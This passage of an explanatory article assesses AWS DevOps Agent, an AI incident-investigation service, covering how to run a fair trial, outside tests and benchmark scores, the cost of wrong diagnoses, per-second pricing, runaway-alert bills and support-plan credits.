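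Other comparisons use figures that measure different things. AWS reports that Property Finder now gets from an alert to a proposed code change in 14 minutes, "down from 2 to 3 days for detection alone". But detection ends when somebody learns of the problem, which is roughly when the 14 minutes start.

AWS suggests that new customers have the agent investigate an incident from the past 30 days. This is an easy way to try the product, but it gives the agent an advantage over investigating a live incident. The fix may already be in the code repository and the cause in the ticket, and the agent may be able to read both.

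A fairer trial would use new incidents. The agent would investigate all of them, but the engineer on call would see its report in only half, chosen at random. The company would withhold the other reports until the service was working again. It would measure resolution time from the first alert and count every incident, including those in which the agent failed or misled the engineer.

Sealed reports would also give a better measure of accuracy. In normal use, the person who judges the agent's answer has usually read it first and may be inclined to agree with it. In the sealed half, engineers would record the cause before seeing the agent's answer, and a colleague could then compare the two.

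Few managers would withhold a useful report during a major outage, so the company might exclude the most serious incidents from the trial or open the report after 15 minutes. The trial would probably need at least several dozen incidents in each half, and the company should compare medians as well as averages. It could also let the control group use CloudWatch investigations, a simpler tool that AWS provides at no additional cost, so that the trial measures what the paid agent adds.

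Since June, AWS DevOps Agent customers have been able to record whether each investigation was accurate and follow the results over time, according to AWS's release notes. In October, AWS added reviews that rate a finished investigation as helpful or not helpful. Companies can use these features to compare the agent's investigations with one another, but not with the work of engineers who don't have the agent.

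### Tests by outsiders, and benchmarks

AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* describes the most informative public test, the small hands-on one with mixed results mentioned earlier. The testers deliberately created two faults, and the agent correctly diagnosed one of them, a missing database permission.

In the other, a program tried to update a table called "devops-agent-inventory-v1". The real table's name had no "-v1", and the program had permission to use only the real table, so AWS refused the request with an "access denied" error. The agent found the wrong name in the program's settings, the permission, and the code change behind them, but it recommended changing the permission to match the wrong name.

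This repair would have replaced the "access denied" error with a "not found" error, because the table did not exist. The correct repair was to remove "-v1" from the settings. The agent had all the evidence it needed and could have discovered its mistake by checking whether the table existed. A lenient grader might give this report partial credit, but an engineer who followed it would then have had to fix a second failure.

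Wrong answers like this reduce the time that the agent saves. Suppose an engineer needs 45 minutes to diagnose a typical fault, and the agent needs 10. If the agent is always right, it cuts diagnosis by 78%. Now suppose it is wrong 15% of the time, and each wrong answer costs the engineer 20 minutes on a useless repair before a normal 45-minute diagnosis:

10 + 0.15 × (20 + 45) = 19.75 minutes

The saving falls to 56%, so the agent is still well worth using in this example, but its accuracy matters almost as much as its speed.

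Other outsiders reported strengths. Xtremax tested the agent on simulated incidents and told AWS that the agent found a network fault in 16 minutes, compared with 66 by hand, and identified a root cause that people had at first missed. Hitachi Systems India says that when the agent lacked access to part of a system, it reported which permission it needed and finished the job after receiving it.

Scores on public benchmarks have been far lower than 94%. OpenRCA, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 335 failures from three large software systems. A model must search the telemetry to identify details such as the faulty component, when the failure began and what caused it. The best system in the original paper used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved about 11% of the failures.

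Models have improved a lot since then, so the 11% is a poor guide to what DevOps Agent can do today. DevOps Agent can also read code, deployment records and a company's runbooks, while OpenRCA provides only a fixed store of telemetry. Many of the incidents that AWS's customers describe involve missing permissions or failed Lambda functions, where an error message often points toward the cause. An agent could do very well on these and still struggle with a subtle fault that spreads through dozens of services.

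Megazone's results suggest that accuracy varies in this way even within one company. The agent was right on 80% of container problems and 75% of Lambda errors, Megazone's most common types of incident, but on only 66% to 72% of incidents overall, so it must have done worse on the other types. A company with a different mix of incidents could get quite different results from the same agent.

### What an investigation costs

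AWS charges $0.0083 for each second the agent works, or about $30 an hour. The rate is the same for investigations, incident-prevention reviews, and chat. An 8-minute investigation, the length AWS uses in its examples, costs $3.98. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the investigation pays for itself if it saves the engineer about two and a half minutes.

The WGU incident lasted 28 minutes, and 28 minutes of agent work would cost $14. AWS may have charged the university less, because the agent probably did not work for the whole incident.

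Customer billing records match the published price. Classmethod's *I examined the cost information for AWS DevOps Agent from Cost Explorer* shows that about seven minutes of investigation would have cost $3.55 at the normal rate, and a chat of just under two minutes $0.89, but the free trial covered both.

AWS's sample bills range from $39.84 a month for a small team with 10 investigations to $2,290.80 for a large company with 500 investigations and 40 prevention reviews. The Brazilian bank Banco Bmg says the agent can investigate more than 350 incidents a day. At 8 minutes each, 350 investigations would cost about $1,400 a day, or $42,000 a month, before any credits.

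The number of alerts can affect the bill more than the length of each investigation. In July 2026, a user generated sample alerts in GuardDuty, an AWS service that detects security threats, and forgot that they would reach DevOps Agent. The agent investigated all 406, according to Classmethod's *When Generating Amazon GuardDuty Sample Findings Resulted in a $200 Charge*. It recognized that they were samples only after it had started work on them. The investigations averaged about a minute each and totaled nearly seven hours.

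Corey Quinn of The Duckbill Group, which advises companies on their AWS bills, joked to InfoQ that "MTTR drops from hours to minutes; invoices go from minutes to hours". The joke exaggerates the cost of ordinary use, at $4 per investigation, but it fits the GuardDuty case well.

According to AWS re:Post's *How do I monitor and control AWS DevOps Agent costs?*, customers can set up budget alerts but have no setting that caps the agent's monthly hours. The default limit of three simultaneous investigations per agent space, at $30 an hour each, roughly caps spending at $90 an hour. An alarm that repeatedly triggers investigations from Friday evening to Monday could still cost several thousand dollars.

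AWS re:Post recommends raising alarm thresholds and connecting only production systems to automatic triggers. AWS has since published a skill that estimates the cost of an investigation and lets the team decide whether to start it. Waiting for approval makes sense for expensive investigations during the day, but at 3 a.m. it would remove much of the benefit of an agent that starts work immediately.

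The price also excludes the agent's log searches and trace retrievals, which customers pay for at the normal rates of the services involved. If a log service charges half a cent per gigabyte, ten searches of 200 gigabytes each cost $10, more than twice the price of an 8-minute investigation. A company with very large logs can save money by writing skills that direct the agent to the right log and a narrow time range.

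New customers get a two-month free trial, with 20 hours of investigations, 15 hours of prevention reviews and 20 hours of chat each month. Twenty hours covers 150 eight-minute investigations, so a mid-sized company could run much of the trial described above without paying for the agent's time.

### Credits from support plans

Customers with paid AWS support plans get monthly credits toward the agent, which AWS (2026) presents as "included" in these plans. A 75% credit equals 75% of what the customer paid for support in the previous month, not 75% of the agent's bill.

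The table uses the minimum prices from AWS's support pricing page to work out the smallest credit on each plan.

| Support plan | Minimum monthly price | Credit rate | Smallest credit | 8-minute investigations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Support+ | $29 | 30% | $8.70 | 2 |
| Enterprise Support | $5,000 | 75% | $3,750 | About 940 |
| Unified Operations | $50,000 | 100% | $50,000 | About 12,550 |

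A company that already has Enterprise Support may therefore pay nothing for the agent's time, even with hundreds of incidents a month. The credit would cover the large company's $2,290.80 bill in AWS's example and leave $1,459.20, but unused credit expires at the end of the month. A small company on the cheapest plan would pay for nearly everything after its second investigation.

The credits cover only the agent's working time, so customers still pay for the log searches. Buying a support plan just for the credits would make little sense, since a company would spend $5,000 on Enterprise Support to get $3,750 worth of agent time.
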